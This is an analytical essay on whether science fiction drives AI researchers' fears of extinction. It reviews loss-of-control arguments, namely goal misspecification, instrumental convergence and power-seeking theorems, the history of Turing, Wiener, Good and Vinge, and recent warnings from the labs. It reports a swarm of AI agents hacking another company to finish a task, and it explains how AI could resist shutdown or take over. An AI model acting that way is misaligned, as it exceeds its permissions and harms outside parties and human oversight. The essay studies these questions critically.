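# Science fiction and the risk beliefs of AI researchers

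## What is the dispute, and what evidence could settle it?

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence warn that it could kill every human being, or do harm on a scale close to that. The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures in computing, raised it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, points out. The warning now comes from inside the leading companies as well. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

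Critics often raise the science-fiction objection, that such fears come from films and novels and so deserve little weight. Landymore's *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI* quotes Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complaining of a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on the part of the AI safety community that "saw Terminator too many times", a reference to the film series in which a military computer network turns on humanity.

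The usual reply is that the critics have not examined the argument. David Krueger, an AI researcher, wrote in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that his colleagues were too quick to dismiss outsiders' worries as science fiction and often did not know the arguments. Krueger, who had spent ten years in the field, attributed their lack of concern mainly to culture and history.

Huang and Green discuss where the fear came from, while Krueger discusses whether anyone has answered the reasoning behind it. Most of the evidence people cite in the dispute bears on only one of these questions, so it helps to set out the reasoning before asking about its origins.

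### The argument that AI could escape human control

The argument starts from an ordinary engineering problem. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a system, so they train it on a stand-in, such as a score or a human rating, and the system may learn to satisfy only the stand-in. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of dry tomatoes in its view low and learned to put a bucket over its head. Researchers call this goal misspecification. A related fault, goal misgeneralisation, arises when a system learns the wrong goal because that goal also fits its training. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Both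 faults produce misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend.

Misalignment of this kind is common and mostly harmless. It becomes alarming when combined with instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the stock illustrations: a machine can't fetch the coffee or make paperclips once it is switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the idea its best-known statement in 2012, wrote that such means raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". If it reasons well about means, a system built only to finish a task has a reason to prevent people from interrupting it, even if it isn't conscious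 and doesn't hate humans.

The remaining step concerns the system's ability relative to people's. People can correct or unplug a weak system with bad goals, but they may fail if the system plans better than they do, conceals what it is doing and copies itself to other machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system enough access to do damage.

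Extinction is a further stretch, and Tarsney lists several ways it could happen. A system that gains great power might then achieve a final goal that leaves no room for people. Or it might attack humanity first, because humans could take its power away.

A small calculation gives a rough sense of how strong an argument instrumental convergence provides. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If nothing is known about its goals, so that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, staying on is the better choice three times in four. If staying on offers ninety-nine outcomes instead of three, it is the better choice ninety-nine times in a hundred.

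Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this sort in 2021, and Thorstad sets it out. They defined the power that an agent has in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the present state, V*(s) is the value of the best course of action from there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Roughly, power is how well the agent can expect to do from here, whatever it turns out to value. The theorem compares two states, one of which offers every option the other does and perhaps more. If the rewards are shuffled among the outcomes in every possible way, the state with more options scores higher at least as often as it scores lower. Shutdown permanently leaves the agent with one option, so it does badly in this comparison.

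Thorstad objects that the single shutdown state could be replaced with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can stay forever. The same counting would then favour Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to fix. If one replies that a clever agent would see that all those states amount to much the same thing, then counting states was a poor guide to behaviour in the first place. Developers also do not choose goals at random, so a result about most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards is weak evidence about the agent they trained.

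Thorstad's main objection is about degree. Money is useful for almost anything a person might want, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. A catastrophe would require an AI system to pursue power so single-mindedly that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this. Tarsney is more sympathetic, concluding that the idea contains "at least an element of truth", but that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without already knowing its goals. The prediction is better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case people worry about. He is still unsure how much weight the argument deserves, since giving AI agents the right goals may not be very hard.

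The observed behaviour of AI systems offers some evidence for each side. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. But a chatbot's account of what it would do is weak evidence of what an agent does when it can use tools. In the summer of 2026, the Los Angeles Times reports, a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. The agents used drastic means to complete a set task, as the argument predicts, but what they did fell far short of disempowering humanity. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control.

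### Extinction and catastrophe

Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm short of extinction. There is no agreed threshold for catastrophic harm. Each survey uses its own, so an estimate means little unless the threshold is given. Surveys often group extinction with the permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, in which people may survive but have lost control of what happens to them. The word "existential" usually covers both.

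Loose use of the term "p(doom)", the probability of disaster, hides these differences. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes an estimate of 10% to 25% by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under that label. His figure is for a "catastrophic outcome", so it isn't comparable to Hubinger's figure for extinction within a decade.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, chose to discuss extinction rather than the wider class of catastrophes because extinction is relatively concrete and because nearly everyone agrees that human survival matters. Neither reason implies that extinction is more likely than other catastrophes.

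### Four roles for fiction

A story can motivate someone, as when a fourteen-year-old reads about thinking machines and goes on to become a computer scientist. It can also illustrate a risk. *Don't panic about Skynet-style superintelligence*, from the IET, the British engineering institution, observes that the threat would be a lot harder to explain without the genre's doomsday storylines. A story can serve as a premise, as when someone reasons that real machines will turn on their makers because machines in stories do. It can also be something that people concerned about AI risk distance themselves from. Critch and Krueger name the science-fiction trope as one likely reason why so little technical writing on existential risk existed, and propose to move past it. The campaign group ControlAI offers supporters a prepared response to "This sounds like science fiction" in *Handling Common Reactions*,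 which advises them to show what current AI can do and to recall "impossible" technologies that became real.

The argument depends on fiction only if fiction is one of its premises. The agent in the coin experiment would go to the wrong place whether or not *The Terminator* existed.

Readers can easily mistake an illustration for a premise, though, even when the story doesn't come from a film. The computer scientist Stuart Russell invented the cancer scenario that Thorstad put to GPT-4o, using it to show how a noble goal can go wrong. Thorstad objects that the scenario assumes a superintelligent system with a crude grasp of its instructions. A reader who concludes from it that real systems would behave that way has treated a short piece of fiction as evidence.

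Science fiction is less damaging if it only motivated a researcher to enter the field, but it can still bias their judgment. A researcher who came for the stories may find a machine takeover easy to picture and therefore think it more likely than it is. Fiction can also bias estimates downward. Critch and Krueger say that sensational depictions deterred some academics from the subject, and a scientist who is afraid of looking foolish may set the probability too low.

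### Where a belief comes from and whether it is justified

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false merely by its origin. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive is poor, but it does not make her position wrong. Likewise, the fact that Huang sells the chips companies use to train AI is not grounds for concluding that he is mistaken about extinction.

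The science-fiction objection often shifts from claiming that researchers' beliefs came from fiction to claiming that a scenario must be fantasy because it sounds like a film. The second claim fails because, as the blog post *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument* points out, the same test would rule out nuclear war and extreme global warming.

*Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) states that a belief's history is irrelevant to its truth if the believer has an independent justification for it. Without one, learning that the belief came from an unreliable source may leave it unjustified, though that does not make it false. Klement argues that a belief's source alone can show that the belief is probably false only if the source is wrong much more often than right. He suggests an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions as a rare example. A novel's plot is similar,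 because it contains so many details that its exact sequence of events will almost certainly not happen. The bare claim that people could lose control of a capable machine contains very few details, so the improbability of the plots that writers have built on it does not make the claim itself improbable.

The objection is stronger when it is applied to experts' estimates of the probability of extinction. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that people can't check a chess computer's whole search, so they trust its move because they understand the process that produced it. An expert's estimate is similar, because readers can inspect the steps of the loss-of-control argument but not the intuition that turns them into 10% rather than 1%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has himself offered 10% to 20%, said that anyone giving such estimates is "just making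 a wild guess", as Axios reports. If the number comes from intuition, it is fair to ask what shaped that intuition.

### What the evidence can show

Public statements show what people are willing to say and which reasons they give. If a researcher cites a film as grounds for alarm, that is direct evidence that the researcher uses fiction as a premise. A denial is weaker evidence. Klement remarks that the causes of most of our beliefs are opaque "even to us", so a researcher can sincerely disown *The Terminator* and still have been influenced by it. Speakers' interests can also shape what they say. The Los Angeles Times reports the cynical view that big AI companies talk up the dangers to attract regulation that would hamper new competitors.

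Studies of reading can establish how much science fiction AI researchers read and what they say they took from it. Showing that it changed their beliefs is harder, because an existing interest in intelligent machines may lead people both to read such stories and to worry about the risks. A more informative study would compare researchers who know the technical arguments equally well, to see whether those who read more science fiction worry more. An experiment that randomly assigns stories can isolate their effect on belief, but an effect of one story on members of the public is weak evidence about specialists who have worked in the field for twenty years.

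Opinion surveys can show how common a belief is among a defined group, though the results depend on who answers and how the organisers word the question. They can refute the claim that only a few film enthusiasts are worried. They cannot show whether respondents reached their answers by working through the argument or by absorbing the same culture as everyone else, unless respondents also give their reasons, and self-reported reasons may be unreliable.

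None of this evidence can show whether AI will escape human control. In an older exchange that illustrates this, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* took its main data on the arrival of human-level AI from surveys of researchers, and he offered his own survey in rebuttal. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, replied that he had not addressed the book's explanation of the danger, which was the reason for its influence. To answer that explanation, sceptics have to dispute its steps, and some do. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a rogue AI would run into many physical limits, and that researchers would have several natural checkpoints at which to intervene. The strength of that argument does not depend on science fiction.

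## How did fiction enter early technical writing on dangerous machines?

Scientists warned about dangerous machines decades before *The Terminator* reached cinemas in 1984, and several of them cited stories in their warnings. Later writers on AI risk often cite a 1951 lecture by Turing, a 1960 article by Wiener, a 1965 paper by Good and a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. A simple way to tell whether a story served as a premise or only as an illustration is to remove it and check whether the argument still holds.

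### Turing and *Erewhon*

Turing (1951) gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* as a talk on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. He assumed for the sake of argument that people could build thinking machines, and asked what would happen next. He thought intellectuals would fear for their jobs and struggle to keep up with the machines, since "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would never die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Turing concluded that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

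Butler's *Erewhon*, published anonymously in 1872, describes a society that has banned advanced machinery before the machines can overtake it. As Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* recounts, Butler had already argued outside fiction that machines were gaining ground on people day by day and that people should destroy every one of them. He then developed the idea in "The Book of the Machines", a section of the novel. Turing was therefore pointing his listeners more to Butler's argument than to the novel's plot.

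Turing's argument that machines would overtake people doesn't depend on Butler, because both of the reasons he gives are about machines. His claim that they would then take control is poorly supported with or without the novel, because he doesn't explain why cleverer machines would do so instead of remaining useful. A listener who knew *Erewhon* might have filled that gap from memory, in which case the novel helped persuade them. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, quotes the passage but stops just before Butler's name, which makes the argument neither stronger nor weaker.

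In another warning from 1951, Turing used no story and made a weaker claim, taking seriously the possibility that people would stay in charge. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him as saying that a machine "might think more intelligently than we do". Even if people kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

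### Wiener and the literal-minded wish

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*, he attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that a machine must always stay under its maker's control, and so dismissed Butler's prediction.

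Wiener began his reply with a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest version gives numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and plays whichever move scores highest. A learning version also records past games and adjusts the weights to suit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a machine could clearly beat its programmer. Although the programmer had chosen every factor the machine could use, they couldn't foresee its strategy.

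He next argued that people can correct a machine only if they learn that something has gone wrong early enough to act. For example, a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before stopping the car. If a machine handles information faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

Wiener brought in the stories only after that. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener remarked that the boy might have drowned anyway if he had had to search the library for the right spell. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes for £200 on a magic talisman. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 in consolation. Wiener also mentioned the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who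 frees an imprisoned genie and finds that it has sworn to kill him.

Without the three tales, the argument is that people will get a result they didn't want if the purpose they state for a machine differs from what they want, the machine pursues the stated purpose effectively, and they can't step in before it has finished. The damage will grow with the machine's effectiveness and with the delay before people can step in. Wiener summarized this by saying that people who use such machines had better be sure they have put in "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

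None of these steps involves magic, and Wiener also illustrated them with a bottle factory. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 15,000 bottles a month and can sell 10,000. If the owner checks the warehouse every day, he finds fewer than 200 surplus bottles and changes the instruction, but if he first checks after six months, he finds 30,000. The same wrong instruction becomes ruinous only because of the delay. A trial run at low volume would not have exposed the mistake, because maximum productivity is what the owner wants until output passes 10,000 bottles a month.

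Wiener's most serious example, which follows the same argument as the bottle factory, was a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing even "national survival".

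The stories are in some ways weaker than the argument they illustrate. Wiener introduced them as tales in which magic is literal-minded, but the genie is hostile rather than literal-minded, and hostility plays no part in his reasoning. A talisman takes wishes literally because the author decided that it should, whereas a checkers program has nothing to follow but its weights. The fables also suggest that the trouble lies in misunderstanding, which makes the monkey's paw look dated now that chatbots usually understand what a person means by a request. But Wiener's principle is about which purpose drives the machine, and a system could understand its makers' wishes perfectly while still pursuing the score they trained it on.

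The bottle factory is also invented, which is a fair objection, but a reader can at least check it against real factories. Researchers have since observed the same fault in simulations, including one where an agent meant to water tomatoes used a bucket to make them all look watered. A better objection is to the last step, because the argument is much weaker wherever people can interrupt the machine in time. Wiener accepted this and made his warning conditional on actions "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene.

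Wiener also wrote that the domination by machines that Butler foresaw was coming "nearer and nearer", but his case for this is much weaker. He compared machines to slaves, whose masters want them to be both intelligent and obedient, and supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman owners. This guess about ancient households doesn't show that a machine would try to take power, which later writers on instrumental convergence tried to show. Wiener's argument about purposes gives reason to fear misalignment, and catastrophe if people put a misaligned machine in charge of weapons, but it doesn't by itself show that machines would take over.

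### Good on taking science fiction seriously

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". People would then need to invent nothing more, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that so few people outside science fiction made this point, and wrote that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

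Good recommended fiction as a source of neglected ideas, not as proof, and the story he went on to mention counts against his own conclusion. In it, a machine refuses to design a better machine, which would prevent the intelligence explosion. Good had raised the same difficulty without a story in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself. His solution was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

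The 1962 chapter is close to the 1965 paper without the fiction. Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby for many times the cost, and then one with that of the baby Newton for only slightly more. People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. Muehlhauser traces the idea back to a 1959 report, in which Good wrote that the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

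Good's argument still works without the story, but "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if every machine can design a better one, we don't know how much better each will be. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, the fiftieth is more than 100 times as capable as the first. But if the first redesign raises a score from 100 to 110, and each later gain is half the one before, the score never reaches 120. Both patterns fit Good's definition. In 1962 he had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none.

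Good's interest in the subject also had a technical source. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, cites a 1996 interview in which Good said he wrote the paper after studying artificial neural networks. IBM had asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early machine of that kind. Good was answering a version of the science-fiction objection in 1965, when he expected readers to find his remarks fanciful and insisted that they deserved emphasis "outside of science fiction".

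Good began the paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not mainly issuing a warning at that time. In 1998, in a short autobiography that Barrat later obtained, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### Vinge, novelist and computer scientist

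Vinge taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University and won Hugo Awards, a leading prize in science fiction, for his novels. A critic could trace his fears to fiction more plausibly than those of the other three writers. His first printed piece on the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable, was a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. He presented the fuller version, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended".

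The essay's central idea comes from Good. Vinge quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion but replaced its recommendation to take science fiction seriously with an ellipsis. He then complained that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

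Vinge's essay, unlike Wiener's article, discusses how technological change affects fiction writers themselves. Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers had perhaps felt the "first concrete impact" of the coming change, because they try to write specific stories about future technology and were finding it harder to see ahead. He expected the same dilemma to spread to other creative work, as one of the symptoms people should see more of as the singularity approached. He reported that comic-book writers were already worrying about how to produce spectacular effects once technology made everything visible commonplace.

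So Vinge treated the experience of writing science fiction, but not any plot, as evidence. It is poor evidence, because a novelist who can't picture the world after superhuman intelligence learns only about the limits of novelists, and only by assuming that such intelligence is coming. Without this material, the essay loses one symptom of the approaching change but keeps its main argument, which rests on Good's intelligence explosion and the comparison with animals. That comparison is also weak, because rabbits did not design human beings, whereas people would design at least the first of these machines and could try to choose its goals.

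### The advisers to *2001*

Ideas also passed from researchers to filmmakers. The director Stanley Kubrick consulted Good about supercomputers for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew. He went to Good because of writings such as the 1965 paper. He also consulted Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research.

In a 2011 interview for Web of Stories, Minsky recalled that Kubrick told him nothing exact about the story but wanted the background to be right. Kubrick asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky said that their voices would be good but that he doubted they would understand much of what they were saying. The writer Jeremy Bernstein gave a more optimistic account in a report written during production and excerpted on the website Afflictor. He wrote that Kubrick was pleased to learn from Minsky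 that the things he planned to have his computers do were likely by 2001. Minsky gave his interview some forty-five years after Bernstein's report, so his more cautious answer may partly reflect hindsight. Minsky does not suggest in either account that the computer should turn on the crew. He did influence the look of the film. He drew a pair of mechanical hands for a space module on the back of an envelope, and Kubrick had them built. Minsky later co-wrote a novel about AI, *The Turing Option* (1992), with the science-fiction author Harry Harrison.

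This history makes it harder to infer that a warning came from fiction because it resembles fiction. A modern warning may sound like *2001* partly because Kubrick took advice from people already thinking about such machines. Turing, Wiener and Good had all published their arguments before the film came out, so it cannot explain their concern. Older fiction might explain some of it, since Turing and Wiener both mentioned the novelist Samuel Butler.

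### Yudkowsky against fictional evidence

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, complained that people often brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when the subject arose. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* explains that this is a mistake because the events of a film never happened, so nobody can generalise from them as they could from a historical case. A storyteller also has to choose one outcome and its details, and chooses them to make a good story, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit to being unsure.

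Yudkowsky was also concerned about people who know that the film is invented. A film makes a scenario easy to picture, but it can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Someone who spends an hour explaining why real AI won't resemble the Terminator is still discussing AI in the film's terms. The same rule excludes comforting stories, since a film in which the heroes switch off the machine is no evidence that real people could.

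The Singularity Institute took the same line in a 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues, declaring an interest in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". The paper dismissed the idea of a "robot rebellion" by machines that resent their low status as science fiction. It saw the danger in competition for scarce resources, which people need to survive and AI systems might use for something else.

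## What do founders and researchers say about fiction when they discuss risk today?

Technology founders often name novels they love, but the most prominent recent warnings about AI cite events inside the laboratories. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 about people who treat films as evidence, and today's founders and laboratory staff rarely make that mistake in their main public statements. They mostly mention fiction as something that inspired them, and occasionally use it as an illustration.

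### Novels that founders say inspired them

The magazine Nautilus links several technology billionaires to science fiction. It links Bill Gates to *Stranger in a Strange Land*, about a visitor from Mars. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has named Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, a novel about hackers and computer viruses in a grim Los Angeles. Jeff Bezos cites Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, about a utopia of humanoids and artificial intelligences, much of it run by powerful AIs called Minds. Elon Musk named three of the drone ships on which SpaceX lands its rockets after Culture starships, and has tweeted that he is "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks".

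These remarks are about taste and ambition, and none offers a novel as a reason to think AI is safe or dangerous. In his tweet, Musk expresses sympathy for a kind of society but doesn't predict one. If he did reason from Banks, he would expect advanced AI to turn out well. Yet when Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The Culture may have made it easy for Musk to imagine very capable machines, but that could equally encourage hope or fear.

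Readers of gloomy novels don't always become gloomy about the future. The novelist Charles Stross told Nautilus that futures like the one in *Snow Crash* are achievable but "absolutely shouldn't be built". The novelist N. K. Jemisin said that quite a few of the books billionaires cite are warnings about what happens if billionaires and technocrats take over. Cory Doctorow wrote his first novel to show how horrific an economy based on reputation would be, but many readers have written to tell him they plan to build the technology in it. Inferring someone's beliefs about AI from their favourite books is therefore risky.

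Jemisin doubts that science fiction influenced these men at all, and thinks they say it did to seem smart. She offers no evidence, but founders do have a motive to present their companies as the fulfilment of a great story, and it is hard to check how a book affected someone as a teenager decades ago.

Some founders explain their careers without mentioning a novel. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that it would become the most effective way to speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This account is also a self-report, and a chief executive has reasons to choose an attractive explanation.

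### Hopeful fiction and optimism about AI

Stross directs the science-fiction objection at AI enthusiasts, though critics usually direct it at people who fear AI. He told Nautilus that AI has become the centrepiece of a "secular apocalyptic religion". He says its followers want to create superhumanly intelligent slaves who will solve humanity's problems and then upload human minds into a virtual heaven. Doctorow, more mildly, argues that writers used stories about thinking machines as allegories to ask what consciousness is and which beings deserve moral consideration, and that technologists mistook the allegories for product plans.

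The test for this criticism, as for fear, is to remove the story and see what remains. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. He named an earlier essay on these benefits *Machines of Loving Grace*, after a Richard Brautigan poem in which kindly machines watch over people, but the title isn't part of his argument. His forecast may be far too optimistic, and a sceptic can dispute it with facts about how long clinical trials take, without mentioning Brautigan or Banks.

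Stross's own rebuttal is that nobody clearly understands the mechanisms of consciousness. That is a good objection to plans for uploading minds but a poor one to AI drug discovery, which doesn't require a conscious machine. But expecting AI to be benevolent because Banks's Minds are benevolent is the same mistake as fearing it because of *The Terminator*.

Published fiction probably leans towards disaster. The novelist David Brin told Nautilus that optimism is much harder to dramatise than apocalypse, and Lois McMaster Bujold said that fiction rewards drama over prudent problem-solving. Anyone who treated all AI stories as a fair sample of possible futures would therefore be too gloomy. But people choose what they read, and two of the four billionaires Nautilus names favour the same fictional utopia. Four readers are too few to establish a pattern, but their choices are some evidence against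 the idea that science fiction mainly makes its fans afraid.

Brin also defends dark stories. He says retired military officers credit works such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *WarGames* with prompting changes that helped prevent an accidental nuclear war. This is anecdotal, but it describes a sensible use of fiction. The films gave the officers a reason to check the real systems they were responsible for, and they could base their conclusions on what they found there.

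Optimists about AI can argue their case without hopeful fiction, just as worried researchers can argue theirs without *The Terminator*. The Los Angeles Times reports that optimists appeal to history, because most doomsday scenarios, from the population explosion to the Y2K computer bug, did not come true. But the optimists themselves say that people averted those disasters by noticing the problems and fixing them, so the same history is also a reason to act on warnings about AI.

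### Treebeard and the country of geniuses

The clearest use of fiction by a founder discussing AI policy is in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which begins with a side plot from the fantasy novel *The Lord of the Rings*. Two hobbits try to persuade Treebeard, a wise but slow sentient tree, to defend his forest against an army that is cutting it down. Treebeard needs a full day to say hello to another tree, so getting him and his fellows to act in time is nearly impossible. Amodei compares the hobbits to AI and the trees to political institutions.

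Amodei uses Tolkien's trees as an illustration, and his evidence that AI is moving fast doesn't depend on them. In four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He needs separate evidence that governments are slow, which most readers will supply from experience. The comparison makes the problem look simpler than it is, because Treebeard can see the stumps, whereas governments disagree about how serious the danger from AI is. A government may hesitate because it doubts the evidence, and it would still have those doubts if it could act faster.

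In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Quartz counted twelve references in the essay to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which it explains as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, that work at machine speed and coordinate flawlessly.

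Readers can mistake this imagined country for evidence as easily as they can a film. It is an open question whether millions of AI systems would coordinate flawlessly, but picturing them as a nation makes it tempting to assume they would. Quartz presents the danger as concentrated capability, and that danger would be smaller if the systems often misunderstood or obstructed one another. Evidence on this has to come from observing real groups of AI agents, some of which Amodei discussed in September.

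### What the main warnings give as reasons

Five prominent warnings provide a rough check on whether people who fear AI cite fiction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the shortest, a single sentence calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The second is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies. It asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary.

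The other three appeared within days of one another in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes much of the thread. Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger replied in support, and Amodei's essay followed.

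| Text | Date | Mention of fiction | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement | May 2023 | None | None, beyond the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | None | AI companies may soon automate AI research, capabilities could outrun human understanding and control, and competition discourages anyone from slowing down alone |
| Coxon's thread, in Nairametrics | September 2026 | None | Systems will soon be superhuman, developers lack a rigorous understanding of them, and companies are racing |
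| Hubinger's posts, in the Los Angeles Times | September 2026 | None in the passages the newspaper quotes | He agrees with Coxon and puts the chance of extinction above 10% |
| Amodei's essay | September 2026 | None in his two main reasons | AI is speeding up its own development, and a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had assigned |

These named texts are not a representative sample of what researchers say. They also overlap, because Amodei, Coxon and Hubinger had all signed the July letter.

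The 2023 statement doesn't mention fiction, but this is weak evidence about what shaped its signatories' beliefs, because at 22 words it is too short to give reasons. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble's explanation that people can find it difficult to "voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks". People who already find the subject embarrassing are unlikely to mention fictional killer robots.

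Organisers also word open letters so that many people can sign them. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the July letter for not spelling out the full nature or scope of the existential threats, which allowed people to sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. A drafter who left out extinction to avoid losing signatures would have left out *The Terminator* for the same reason.

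### The comments on the July letter

The signatories' comments are more informative than the letter because each person chose their own words. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the site on 28 July, when it listed 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Seventy signatories, about 6%, had left a public comment, and people who comment may feel more strongly than those who don't.

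None of the seventy cites a novel or a film. They take their comparisons from science or history. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, recalls that Manhattan Project scientists went ahead with their test despite having worried about igniting the atmosphere, and fears that an arms race with China would lead to similar gambles. Ullas Gargi of Meta cites the treaty that protected the ozone layer as a hopeful precedent. Comparisons with real events can mislead too, since a chain reaction follows known physics and nobody has a comparable theory of how fast AI could improve itself. But a reader can look up what happened to the ozone layer and judge whether AI is similar.

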